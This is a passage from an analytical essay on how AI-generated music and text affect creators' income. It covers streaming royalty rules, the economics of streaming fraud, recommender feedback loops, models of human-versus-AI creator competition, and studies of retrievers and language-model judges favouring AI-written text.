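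Most unpaid work therefore continued for at least the first six months, even though each illustration got fewer bookmarks. Some artists without links may have earned money in other ways, so the figures do not neatly separate amateurs from professionals. The least active illustrators, who posted more than before, may have used AI for sketches or details without reporting it.

Unpaid artists also have less time for art. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents, a costume designer and illustrator, planned to leave for a PhD in an unrelated subject. She might keep drawing in the evenings, and she would still count as an active artist on a site like Pixiv. But a long comic or an animated film can take years of full-time work, and the number of people posting single pictures would not show whether fewer artists could afford to take on such long projects.

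## How streaming royalties are split and what AI tracks take

Subscribers to a music service pay a monthly fee for the whole catalogue rather than for individual works, so the service needs a rule for dividing their money among musicians. That rule affects how much money AI-generated tracks can divert from human musicians, and whether people can profit by faking listens to those tracks.

### Two ways to divide the pool

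A streaming service typically keeps about 30% of its revenue and puts the rest into a royalty pool for the people and companies that own the music. Most services divide the pool pro rata, so an artist with 1% of all streams is allotted 1% of the pool. A stream usually means a play of at least 30 seconds.

pro-rata payment = royalty pool × (artist's streams / all streams)

The main alternative is user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played. An artist receives the following amount from each subscriber, and the total is the sum over all subscribers:

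user-centric payment = subscriber's money × (subscriber's streams of the artist / all the subscriber's streams)

Suppose two subscribers each put $7 into the pool. One plays 10 human-made tracks in a month, and the other plays 990 AI-generated ones. Under pro-rata payment, the human artists have 1% of the streams, so they get 1% of the $14, or $0.14. Under user-centric payment, they get $7. The first subscriber never played an AI track, but under pro-rata payment $6.93 of her $7 goes to the people who uploaded the AI tracks.

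The difference arises because one subscriber plays far more than the other. It would be the same if the 990 tracks were human-made. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) gives an example with two artists and three subscribers who pay $1 each. The first artist has 110 streams, 100 of them from one fan, and the second has 30 streams from two people. Pro-rata payment gives the artists $2.36 and $0.64, while user-centric payment gives them $1.33 and $1.67.

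User-centric payment would therefore protect human musicians only if AI music appeals mostly to heavy listeners, such as people who leave background music on all day. If mostly light listeners chose it, user-centric payment would send more money to AI tracks than pro-rata payment does. If everyone played the same percentage of AI tracks, both methods would pay those tracks the same amount.

Pro-rata payment also makes the distinction between dilution and displacement less important than it is for books. An AI track takes money from human artists only when people play it, but it does so even if they listen to as much human music as before. Suppose the pool is $4,000 and subscribers stream a million human-made tracks. If they also play 50,000 AI tracks while they sleep, human artists lose $190. If they play the AI tracks instead of 50,000 human ones, human artists lose $200. The loss would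 be smaller only if AI music attracted new subscribers, whose fees would enlarge the pool.

Economists disagree about which method is fairer. In *Monotonicity in streaming problems*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2026) tested whether artists never do worse when people play them more. Pro-rata payment passed all five of their tests, and user-centric payment passed only one. Under user-centric payment, for example, an artist gets 30% of one subscriber's money for 30 of that subscriber's 100 streams, but 50% of another subscriber's money for only 10 streams out of 20.

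Some of the other failures matter less, because the tests compare artists' scores rather than their earnings, and under pro-rata payment an artist's score is the number of streams. Suppose a service's only subscriber goes from playing two artists 5 times each to playing the first 10 times and the second 90 times. User-centric payment fails the test because the first artist's score falls from a half to a tenth despite the extra streams. Pro-rata payment passes because the artist's score rises from 5 to 10, but the artist's share of the money would still fall from a half to a tenth.

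### What Spotify's payouts show about income

Spotify (2026) reports that it paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, about 10% more than the year before. Eighty artists generated over $10 million each, more than 1,500 passed $1 million, and more than 13,800 passed $100,000. The 100,000th-highest earner generated about $7,300, compared with about $350 for the artist in that position in 2015.

The number of artists above $100,000 grew by nearly 1,400, or about 11%, roughly in line with total payouts. These figures show no sign that AI tracks hurt successful musicians in 2025, but a growing pool can hide a fall in the share going to human-made music. If the pool grows by 10% and AI tracks go from nothing to 1% of it, human-made music still earns about 9% more than before.

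The twentyfold rise for the 100,000th artist is also less impressive than it sounds. If many more people release music now than in 2015, the artist at that rank today is in a much higher percentile than the one who held it then. The rise may also not reflect how beginners fared. Spotify reports that more than 90% of the royalties of self-releasing artists went to those who had been releasing music for over a year. The company presents this as evidence of lasting careers, but it also means that artists in their first year shared less than 10% of the money.

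Spotify pays these sums to rights holders, usually labels and publishers, so they are not what musicians take home. Moderelli (2026), in *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*, cites a 2024 estimate by the consulting firm MIDiA Research that the service keeps 30% of streaming money, while labels, distributors and performers share 56% and the publishing side gets 14%. Songwriters receive 68% of the publishing part, or about 9.5% of the total, and co-writers split that among themselves.

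If a four-piece band generates $7,300 in a year and its label passes on a quarter, each member gets about $456, before the cost of making the music. A solo musician who owns her recordings might keep most of the $7,300. Spotify's figures don't distinguish between the two cases. They also count artist names, so one person with five names can appear as five artists.

The figures also leave out other income. According to Hellman's *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (2026), Spotify accounts for roughly 30% of recorded music revenue, and many musicians earn more from concerts. To find out whether AI is reducing musicians' income, researchers would need several years of records showing what individual musicians received from all these sources.

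### How much AI music people play

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. It received about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, 44% of all deliveries, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. By June, it was receiving close to 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries for the first time. That leaves about 95,000 other tracks a day in April and at most about 90,000 in June, so AI tracks account for all of the growth in deliveries. Similarly, in the book market, the number of human-written books held steady while AI books were added.

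These tracks get 1–3% of Deezer's streams. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, the rate Wendel gives for 2025, the genuine ones make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer. This estimate is rough because it applies a 2025 fraud rate to the latest share of streams. The 85% is also a maximum, and at 70% the range would be 0.3–0.9%. Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects, so human musicians lose money mainly to the genuine ones. If AI tracks took 0.15–0.45% of Spotify's $11 billion, they would collect about $17–50 million a year.

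Wendel concludes from the fraud rate that people upload AI tracks mainly to cheat. But the rate measures streams, and a few large operations could use bots to produce most of those. Most people who upload AI music may be hobbyists whose tracks almost nobody plays.

Because Deezer doesn't recommend the AI tracks it detects, people hear one only if they search for it, follow a link or already have it in their library. Wendel says Deezer excludes these tracks to stop them from diluting the royalty pool, so a low share is partly what Deezer intended.

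Apple Music may better show how AI music does on a more open platform. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*, an Apple executive said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are fully AI-generated, but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. In a May letter, the company put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays. According to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*, the measures in the letter include penalties for fraud and the removal of AI songs whose streams are mostly manipulated, but not a general exclusion from recommendations. Apple's editors still choose much of what it promotes, though, and they may well avoid AI music.

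An industry report covered in Advanced Television's *How the music Industry is battling AI music flood* also puts AI music below 1% of streams. The similar figures suggest that exclusion isn't the only reason people play so little of it. But the figures come largely from companies that want to reassure musicians and labels. Apple and Deezer also count only fully AI-generated tracks, so their figures would leave out a hit that a songwriter made with AI vocals or an AI backing track.

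In September 2026, Spotify began excluding music by "AI Personas", artist profiles built around an AI-generated identity, from its recommendations by default. Spotify could provide a better test by publishing these artists' share of streams before and after the change, which would let outsiders see how much of their audience had come from recommendations.

Most human-made tracks do no better than AI music at finding an audience. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* gives figures from Luminate, which tracks music sales and streaming. Of the 253 million tracks on streaming services at the end of 2025, nearly half received fewer than ten streams that year, and 88% received fewer than 1,000. Advanced Television reports that the top 0.2% of tracks get 60–80% of all listening. AI tracks would have to be among those roughly half a million tracks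 to take much of the royalty pool.

### The claim that almost 40% of new music uses AI

In August 2026, several outlets, including Euronews in *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026), reported that almost 40% of the music released the previous month had used AI. The figure comes from SubmitHub, a website where musicians send their tracks to playlist makers and blogs. Simpson reports in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* that SubmitHub ran more than a million tracks through its own detector, which classified 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI-generated audio that people had modified or processed.

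Only the 23.2% is comparable with Deezer's and Apple's figures, and it is lower than both. The companies use different detectors and may not receive the same music, so it is hard to tell which figure is most accurate for music as a whole.

The detector may also be wrong about some of the tracks. When SubmitHub asked artists whose music it had flagged in 2026, 31% said they had used no AI tools. If they were all telling the truth and the same rate applied to the July tracks, the total would fall from 38.5% to about 27%. The detector would then be flagging about one in six human-made tracks, which contradicts the 99.4% accuracy that SubmitHub attributes to a third-party test. SubmitHub assumes that nearly a third of AI users hide it. Probably some of these artists were wrongly flagged and others hid their AI use. Testing the detector on tracks from before AI music generators existed would help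 show how common each is.

AI tracks are less common among the music that people try to promote. SubmitHub flagged about 11% of the tracks musicians uploaded to its own site in a recent month as AI. Playlist makers and bloggers approved 16% of the flagged submissions and 31% of the others. Many of them don't want AI music and use the site's detector to avoid it, so their choices are not a blind test of quality.

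### How fake listeners make money

Streaming fraud works because a fake listener can earn more in royalties than its subscription costs. In September 2024, US authorities charged a musician, Michael Smith, with running such a scheme. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) reports that court documents describe hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs and more than a thousand bot accounts. The bots, which all had paid subscriptions, streamed the songs billions of times on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, and Smith received over $10 million in royalties.

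Moderelli puts Spotify's average payment at $0.003–0.005 per stream. At $0.004, an account that costs $10 a month pays for itself after 2,500 streams. A bot that plays 30 seconds of each song can get there in 21 hours, and any streams after that are profit. Such a bot would be easy to spot, so fraudsters do better with many accounts that each play a more believable amount.

Smith's bots played AI-generated songs. If a dozen songs by an unknown musician had hundreds of millions of streams each, the services would notice, but two billion streams spread over 500,000 songs come to only 4,000 per song. Before music generators, a fraudster would have had to record or buy all those songs.

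People can exploit the payment rule without AI. Yu (2026) recalls in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* that the band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept. The listeners were real, but their overnight streams still took royalties from other artists.

### Would user-centric payment stop the fraud?

User-centric payment removes the profit from bots like Smith's, because an account that costs $10 puts $7 into the pool and can return at most that $7 to its owner, however many songs it plays. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding fake subscribers and paying their fees can be profitable under pro-rata payment but never under user-centric payment. They also prove that detecting suspicious activity under pro-rata payment is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

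The proof assumes that the fraudster pays for each account. Someone who hijacked other people's accounts would pay nothing and could still collect up to $7 from each under user-centric payment. User-centric payment also does nothing about AI music that real subscribers choose to play, an issue Ghosh and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

Yu defends pro-rata payment, arguing that detection can make fraud unprofitable even if it is imperfect. In his model, each fake account can play up to a certain number of tracks before the service notices and removes its streams. For an artist with almost no real listeners, fraud pays only if:

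(undetected streams per fake account / streams per average account) > (cost of a fake account / the part of that cost that reaches the pool)

Suppose a fake account costs $10.50, including 50 cents to run the bot, and $7 of that reaches the pool. The right-hand side is then 1.5. If the average subscriber plays 500 tracks a month, the service can make fraud unprofitable by catching every fake account that plays more than 750. If identity checks raised the cost of a fake account to $21, the service would only need to catch those that play more than 1,500.

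Yu also finds that profitable fraud has a limit, because each fake stream lowers the value of every other stream until adding more is no longer worth the cost. He calls this reassuring, but the limit can be very high. If each fake account cost $10.50 and could play 1,000 tracks a month without being caught, by his formula a large service could have as many fake streams as real ones, and honest artists would lose a quarter of their income. At 5,000 tracks per account, there could be 17 fake streams for every real one, and honest artists would lose 85%.

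Pro-rata payment therefore depends on good fraud detection. Music In Africa reports that Apple Music excluded about two billion manipulated streams in 2025, less than 0.5% of activity, and returned the money to the pool. Those figures include only the fraud Apple caught. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that fraud costs the industry $300 million a year.

Yu suggests that services mix pro-rata and user-centric payment, with enough weight on user-centric payment to make fraud unprofitable. The better a service detects fraud, the closer it could stay to pro-rata payment.

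### Minimum streams and background music

Since 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks that reach 1,000 streams within a year. Moderelli reports that the rule ended payments for as much as 86% of the music on the service. At $0.004 per stream, a track just below the threshold loses about $4 a year, and a musician whose 12 album tracks each get 500 streams loses $24.

The rule could cost a mass producer of AI music far more. A company with 100,000 tracks at 500 streams each would lose $200,000 a year. A threshold could therefore discourage companies from flooding a service with little-played tracks, at a small cost to each human beginner. Beginners may still resent it, since the money goes to artists with larger audiences.

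The 1,000-stream threshold is much less useful against fraud, because a fraudster can point the bots at fewer songs until each one passes it. If Smith had spread two billion streams evenly over 500,000 of his songs, most of them would have qualified anyway. Yu finds that unless the threshold is high, it either fails to deter fraud or leaves all artists worse off.

Since June 2026, TIDAL, a smaller service, has had a policy of paying no royalties on tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated. Schmahl points out in Gearnews that Spotify still pays AI Personas normally, even though it no longer recommends them by default.

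Cheap commissioned music posed a similar problem before AI did. A production company can pay a pianist a flat fee for some quiet pieces, release them under invented names and keep the royalties. People who play the pieces to fall asleep have little reason to look up the artist. If the company pays $500 for a piece that gets a million streams, it collects about $4,000 in royalties. Other musicians lose the same amount whether a pianist or an AI model made the piece.

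The commissioned piece still provides work. The pianist earns $500, makes choices about how the music sounds and can refuse the job. If the company generates the piece with AI instead, it saves the fee, and one more person loses a small influence over what people hear.

### The forecast that a quarter of income is at risk

The consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, forecast a much larger loss than you would expect from today's figures. Wendel reports that they put almost a quarter of creators' income, or up to €4 billion, "at risk" by 2028. Deezer took part in the study, and both Deezer and CISAC have an interest in drawing attention to the threat.

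The two numbers imply that creators would otherwise earn about €16 billion. Wendel doesn't give the assumptions behind them, such as how much listening AI music would win or how many clients would stop commissioning composers. "At risk" is also vaguer than "lost", and could describe either a fall from today's income or a shortfall against what creators would have earned without AI. If royalties grew by 10% a year for three years and AI then took a quarter of them, creators would face a large shortfall but earn almost exactly what they did at the start.

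Based on streaming data so far, AI tracks are nowhere near taking a quarter of the royalty pool. If they have 0.5% of genuine listening at the end of 2026, they would need 50 times that share to do so. To get there by the end of 2028, their share would have to grow about sevenfold each year. The number of AI tracks delivered to Deezer has grown quickly, but tracks that few people play don't reduce anyone's royalties by much. Streaming services have also begun to restrict AI music, which makes rapid growth in listening less likely.

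The forecast could still be more accurate than it looks from the streaming data, because composers also earn money from films, games, advertisements and shops. The businesses that buy this music want something suitable at a low price and may not care who made it. If an advertising agency generates a jingle instead of commissioning one, a composer loses income, but the loss doesn't appear in the streaming figures from Deezer or Apple.

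## How recommender systems amplify early advantages

Most listeners and readers choose from a short list that software shows them. A recommender system ranks works for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, play or buy. It could turn a small lead for AI-made works into a large one, or rank them so low that hardly anyone finds them.

### How the loop works

The software ranks the works, and people mostly look at the top few. The service then retrains the software on their clicks and ranks the works again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data it learns from next. A work near the top gets more clicks partly because more people saw it, but the software can wrongly treat those extra clicks as a sign of greater appeal.

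A simple formula shows when a lead grows. Suppose each work's exposure in the next round depends on its share of clicks in this one:

next share of exposure = shareᵍ / (sum of every work's shareᵍ)

The power g sets how steeply exposure rises with popularity. It depends on how closely the ranking follows past clicks and how rarely people look below the top. Suppose two songs are equally likely to be clicked when seen, but one has 60% of the clicks so far and the other has 40%. With g = 2, the leading song's share of the next clicks is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%.

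| Power | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 60/40 | 55/45 | 53/47 | 51/49 |
| g = 1 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| g = 2 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 84/16 | 96/4 |

With g = 1, neither song gains share on average, though chance can still move the shares. A service might bring g below 1 by promoting less popular works, and the lead would then shrink.

A strong feedback loop can also make the better song lose. Suppose people are 20% more likely to click the second song when they see it. With g = 1, its share rises from 40% to 44%, 49% and then 54%. With g = 2, its share falls to 35%, 25% and then 12%. It would have needed a starting share above about 45% to win. Early luck played a similar role in the Music Lab experiment.

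### What a flood of AI works adds

A new work has no clicks, so a service has to show it to some people to find out how they respond. Suppose a service sets aside a million views a day to test 1,000 new works, which gives each work 1,000 views. About 91% of the time, a work that 3% of viewers click will get more clicks than one that 2% click. If 9,000 AI works are added, each work gets only 100 views, and the work with the higher click rate gets more clicks only about 59% of the time. The loop then builds on early results that depend much more on luck.

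In this example, AI works also take 90% of the trial views, and a single company could own thousands of those works. The service could limit the number of trials per uploader, or try out only works by artists who have done well before. The second option would protect established musicians but shut out beginners, even if no listener had switched to AI music.

The loop favours works that are popular early, whether people or AI made them. AI-written ebooks attract far fewer ratings than other books in the same category, so a ranking based on popularity should push most of them down. It would help the minority that start well, even if the early clicks came from bots.

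### What simulations have found

Researchers have mostly studied the feedback loop through simulations, because platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on them. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated a service with invented users and found that the loop made users' choices more alike and served them less well. For *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users picked from the recommended films, usually those near the top of the list.

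Over time, all three recommenders suggested more popular films and a narrower range of them. Women had given only a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes changed more than men's, moving towards those of the male majority. Mansoury and colleagues point out that these changes in the records don't show that anyone's real tastes changed. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, adds that people who follow the crowd can skew the data further, even without the ranking's influence.

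*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic simulation, in which users sometimes follow recommendations and sometimes choose for themselves. The simulated service retrains its software every month for two years. The researchers tested eight recommenders, using the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm.

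In the Amazon data, purchases generally became more concentrated the more often users followed recommendations. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everyone always did. When users followed that recommender 80% of the time instead of 20%, coffee sales were 36% higher and electrical outlet sales were 86% lower. The effect on Last.fm was much milder. One recommender there, which suggests artists similar to those a user already plays, brought new listeners to niche artists.

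The results for individual users are harder to interpret. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. But individual users' choices became less even over that period at every rate of following recommendations, including zero. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop gradually narrows what each person consumes, but recommendations can't be the main cause of a decline that also happens when nobody follows them. A likelier cause is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a user's options from that user's past favourites.

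### What happens on real services

Field studies disagree about whether recommendations narrow or widen what people consume. According to the review by Barlacchi and colleagues, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found that recommendations led shoppers to explore more products, while overall sales became more concentrated. Two teams studying Spotify, one led by Ashton Anderson and the other by David Holtz, found that recommendations reduced the variety of what individuals listened to. In politics, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran a large experiment and found no short-term filter-bubble effect on attitudes, but another team found that chains of recommendations led users to more extreme content.

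Researchers probably disagree partly because they compare recommendations with different alternatives. Personalised suggestions can spread attention over more works than a single bestseller list does, because different people see different suggestions, but they may still offer each person less variety than browsing or asking friends would. Niche musicians can keep an audience if each listener sticks to one genre, as long as those genres differ between listeners, but not if everyone ends up with the same few songs.

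All these studies are about services before AI-made works were common, so they can't show whether recommenders help such works more than human ones.

### How creators adapt to the ranking

Creators also change what they make to suit recommender systems. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) notes that musicians have altered the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's recommendations and payment rules. The paper models when such creators converge on one kind of work and when they specialise.

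In the model, each work has scores for several qualities, such as suspense and humour, and each user values those qualities differently. The service shows each user the one work that suits them best. A creator earns one unit for each user won:

profit = number of users won − (size of the scores)ᵝ

The cost of a work is the size of its scores raised to the power β, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A higher β makes costs rise faster as a work gets better. Suppose one reader cares only about suspense and another only about humour. A book that scores 1 for one quality and 0 for the other costs 1 to make, so two separate books, one for each reader, cost 2 in total whatever β is. A single book that scores 1 for both has a size of √2, so it costs about 1.4 if β = 1, 2 if β = 2 and 4 if β = 4. Creators can therefore all settle on the same mixture of suspense and humour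 if β is 2 or less, but above 2 they do better by specialising.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that competition reduces profit to zero when everyone makes the same kind of work, but that specialists can stay profitable. They also prove that the number of creators has no effect on whether they specialise. In this model, neither a large increase in AI works nor a tool that halved everyone's costs would by itself push creators into one genre. AI would have that effect if it lowered β, so that a book that is good in every respect cost little more to produce than a book that is good in one. Human creators would then lose the protection from competition that specialising gives them.

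In the model, the service has perfect information about everyone's tastes from the start, so there is no feedback loop and early luck has no effect.

### When the competitor learns from people

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, modelled a market in which one competitor is a generative model that learns from the others. Each person decides how much to create on a topic, in a measure that combines quantity and quality. If people create s in total, then:

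AI's output = α × sᵇ

audience = μ × sᵐ

one person's share of the audience = that person's output / (s + AI's output)

The exponents b and m lie between 0 and 1, so more human work improves the AI and attracts a larger audience, but with diminishing returns. α measures how well the AI uses what it learns, and μ measures how popular the topic is. Creating also places a burden on each person, which grows faster the more they create.

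Suppose α = 1 and b = 0.5. If people create 100 units, the AI creates 10 and gets one-eleventh of the audience. If people cut back to 25 units, the AI's output falls to 5, but its share of the audience rises to one-sixth.

Yao and colleagues prove that this competition has exactly one stable outcome if the AI's output grows with human work at least as fast as the audience does (b ≥ m). On a single topic, every person still creates something in that outcome. In a large market, the AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor, but that factor can be large. With α = 10 and the other settings from their simulations, the proof guarantees only that human output stays above about a ninth of its upper limit.

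In a second version, anyone can switch to AI and create at no cost. On a single topic, a stable outcome exists if b + m is at least 1, and the least efficient creators are the ones who switch. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly everyone switches. In simulations, total human output and earnings fell as the AI improved, but those who still worked without it earned more on average because weaker rivals had switched. With five topics, people moved from popular topics to niche ones once the AI learned quickly enough, as some artists have done on the stock image site and Pixiv.

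With several topics, the second version may have no stable outcome. One creator switches to AI, and a rival responds by making less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working without it. The rival now switches to AI, and the cycle starts again.

The model's assumptions make coexistence much easier than it would be in practice. In the first version, people never stop creating entirely because the first small piece of work takes almost no effort, and they have no rent to pay and no better job to take. The model also assumes that the AI would produce nothing if people stopped creating. Real companies keep their trained models and archives, so their systems could still write thrillers if every thriller writer quit, although they might miss later changes in taste. Companies can also generate as many works as they like, however little people are making. Finally,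 the model divides attention in proportion to output, so it leaves out feedback loops that enlarge early leads.

Other models have less hopeful results. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models the competition over time and finds that, in some domains, people eventually stop creating on every topic. In those domains, a creator can at most delay this and earn as much as possible before it happens.

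*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators who use AI tools that draw on one another's work. Each creator can save effort by relying on the others, who then have less reason to make an effort themselves. If a platform divides attention in proportion to quality, or gives it all to the best work, there may then be no stable outcome. The paper proposes that the platform instead give each creator a preset amount of attention that depends on the quality of their own work, regardless of the quality of their rivals' work.

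Publishers now also compete for citations in the answers of AI systems that respond to questions directly. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a system cites only the source closest to its answer, publishers may never stop rewriting their pages. The system builds the answer partly from those pages, so each rewrite can change the answer that the other publishers are trying to match. In the paper's simulations, rules that stopped this rewriting sometimes left users and publishers worse off overall.

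### Whether software prefers AI-written text

AI works would have a built-in advantage if ranking software favoured AI-written text over human text with the same content. Researchers have found this tendency, called source bias, in neural retrievers, which are search programs that typically turn questions and documents into lists of numbers and look for the closest match.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed human-written documents with versions rewritten by the language model Llama 2. Four retrievers ranked the AI versions higher, consistent with earlier findings. But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions matched with relevant passages.

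To see whether training on MS MARCO was responsible for the preference for AI text, Xion and Nejdl tested the retriever Contriever with and without it. In a search for scientific documents, Contriever without the training ranked the human version of the right document first for 27.7% of queries and the AI version first for 22.7%. With the training, the preference reversed, and the human version came first for 24.0% of queries and the AI version for 31.0%.

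*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked as relevant favoured AI text on every dataset, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results. When the researchers trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, the number of comparisons in which these retrievers favoured AI text rose from 16 to 38 out of 42.

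Huang and colleagues think the software learns a shortcut. Passages marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than others, and so does AI text. But predictability had only a tiny correlation with the retrievers' scores, between −0.02 and −0.03 for the usual measure, on which lower numbers mean more predictable text. Xion and Nejdl also found that it explained little. The exact cue is unclear, but Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing training examples with more similar styles, and also by removing the style-related part of the numbers that represent each document.

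This bias probably matters more for search engines than for book or music services, which can rank works by what people buy and play.

### Language models as judges

Language models can also choose between two texts. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked them to recommend one from each pair. People chose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who or what had written each description.

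| Item described | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is very large, but the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The film summaries may also have differed in content, because the models wrote them from just the title and year. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Zekai Yu (2025) questions whether the models were responding to AI authorship, since nothing told them who had written each text.

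*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of 21,828 choices, supports the main finding but not the idea that models favour their own writing. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of the texts would predict, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. They seem to share a preference for AI prose, so one AI-written description could give a seller an advantage with all of them. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the texts typically decided the choice for about 40% of items.

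*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that language models judging summaries also preferred machine-written ones to human ones, even when the writer was a small model with a billion parameters. Such a model is unlikely to summarise better than a person, so the judges were probably responding to style.

In fiction, the preference disappeared. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles. Thirteen language models then judged which version better matched each style. Without labels, they chose the AI version 49.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for human readers. With correct labels, the models chose it only 29.8% of the time, and with the labels swapped, they chose it 64.1% of the time. Labels thus biased the models against AI authorship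 much more than they biased people.

### If AI agents do the choosing

AI agents that shop or pick reading for people could bring these preferences into the feedback loop. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose for themselves and half leave it to agents, and that people and agents choose as they did in the product test with GPT-4's text. The AI-written description would be chosen 62.5% of the time, compared with 36% if everyone chose for themselves. A ranking with g above 1 would then enlarge the AI-written description's lead instead of the human-written one's.

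But a description is separate from the work, so a novelist can write a book without AI and ask a model for the blurb. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of such help a "gate tax" on people who want fair treatment from AI systems. The tax would burden human authors without reducing the number of human-written novels that people read. The researchers also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade mostly with one another and gradually push people out of the economy.

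For the works themselves, the fiction experiment suggests that agents might even favour human authors if they could see reliable labels. Agents could also weaken the loop by sampling thousands of results, where a person looks at ten, and finding a good book that nobody has bought. That would help little if millions of agents shared the same taste, or if list order determined their choices as often as it did for the models in Żatuchin's analysis.

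### The data that platforms hold

Only simulations and mathematical models have shown early leads growing over years of retraining, creators converging on one genre, or people and AI settling into a stable balance. The tests of retrievers and language models used real software but did not measure whether its biases changed what people read or bought. Barlacchi and colleagues say they know of only two large public datasets that record what people repeatedly bought or played over a long enough period. The Amazon records they used date from 2018–2020 and the Last.fm records from 2006–2008, before generative AI reached either market.

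A streaming service could test the loop directly by taking several thousand new tracks, half of them AI-made, and giving a random half of each group extra recommendations for a week. If the promoted tracks kept pulling further ahead after the week ended, rather than losing their advantage, the loop would be enlarging early leads. Comparing the results for AI-made and human-made tracks would show whether the AI-made ones gained more from a good start.

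The service could also test whether the loop narrows what people hear by keeping some users on recommendations that don't learn from clicks and tracking them for a year or more. For both tests, it would have to publish what it showed people as well as what they played, because play counts alone don't show whether nobody liked a track or nobody saw it.

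## What happens to variety and values when AI makes more of culture

Recommender systems can narrow the range of songs people hear, and AI that writes songs or helps people write them may also change the songs themselves. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide cultural evolution into three processes and argue that AI now affects all of them. Variation is the supply of different ideas and styles, and AI adds to it by combining existing ones, such as the ideas of an avocado and an armchair. Transmission is how people pass culture on, and chatbots now take part in it, for example by explaining a poem to a student. Selection determines which ideas spread, and recommender systems already do much of it.

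AI can widen human culture, as it did in the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would make only once in 10,000 games. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they became much better after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and began to invent moves unlike either its play or older human play. But AlphaGo learned much of its play from games against itself, each with a clear winner, while language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, and stories have no such clear measure of success.

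Brinkmann and colleagues think a few dominant models, trained partly on AI output, could make culture more uniform. They think highly personalised models could instead split it into groups with little in common.

Less variety, a change in values, and values that nobody chose are separate outcomes. If every romance novelist used the same forty plots, readers would have less variety, but the novels might praise the same virtues as before. If a government ordered a chatbot to praise thrift, values might change, but someone would have chosen the change. Researchers have measured the loss of variety many times, mostly in short texts. They have also measured shifts in opinion after a single writing session. The closest evidence on values that nobody chose is about how AI changes readers' impressions of writers' opinions.

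### The picture-and-caption loop

The claim that AI pictures drift towards "visual elevator music" comes from *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). The researchers had Stable Diffusion XL generate a picture from a prompt, had LLaVA describe the picture in at most 50 words, and used the description as the next prompt. They repeated this for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different starting prompts, at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

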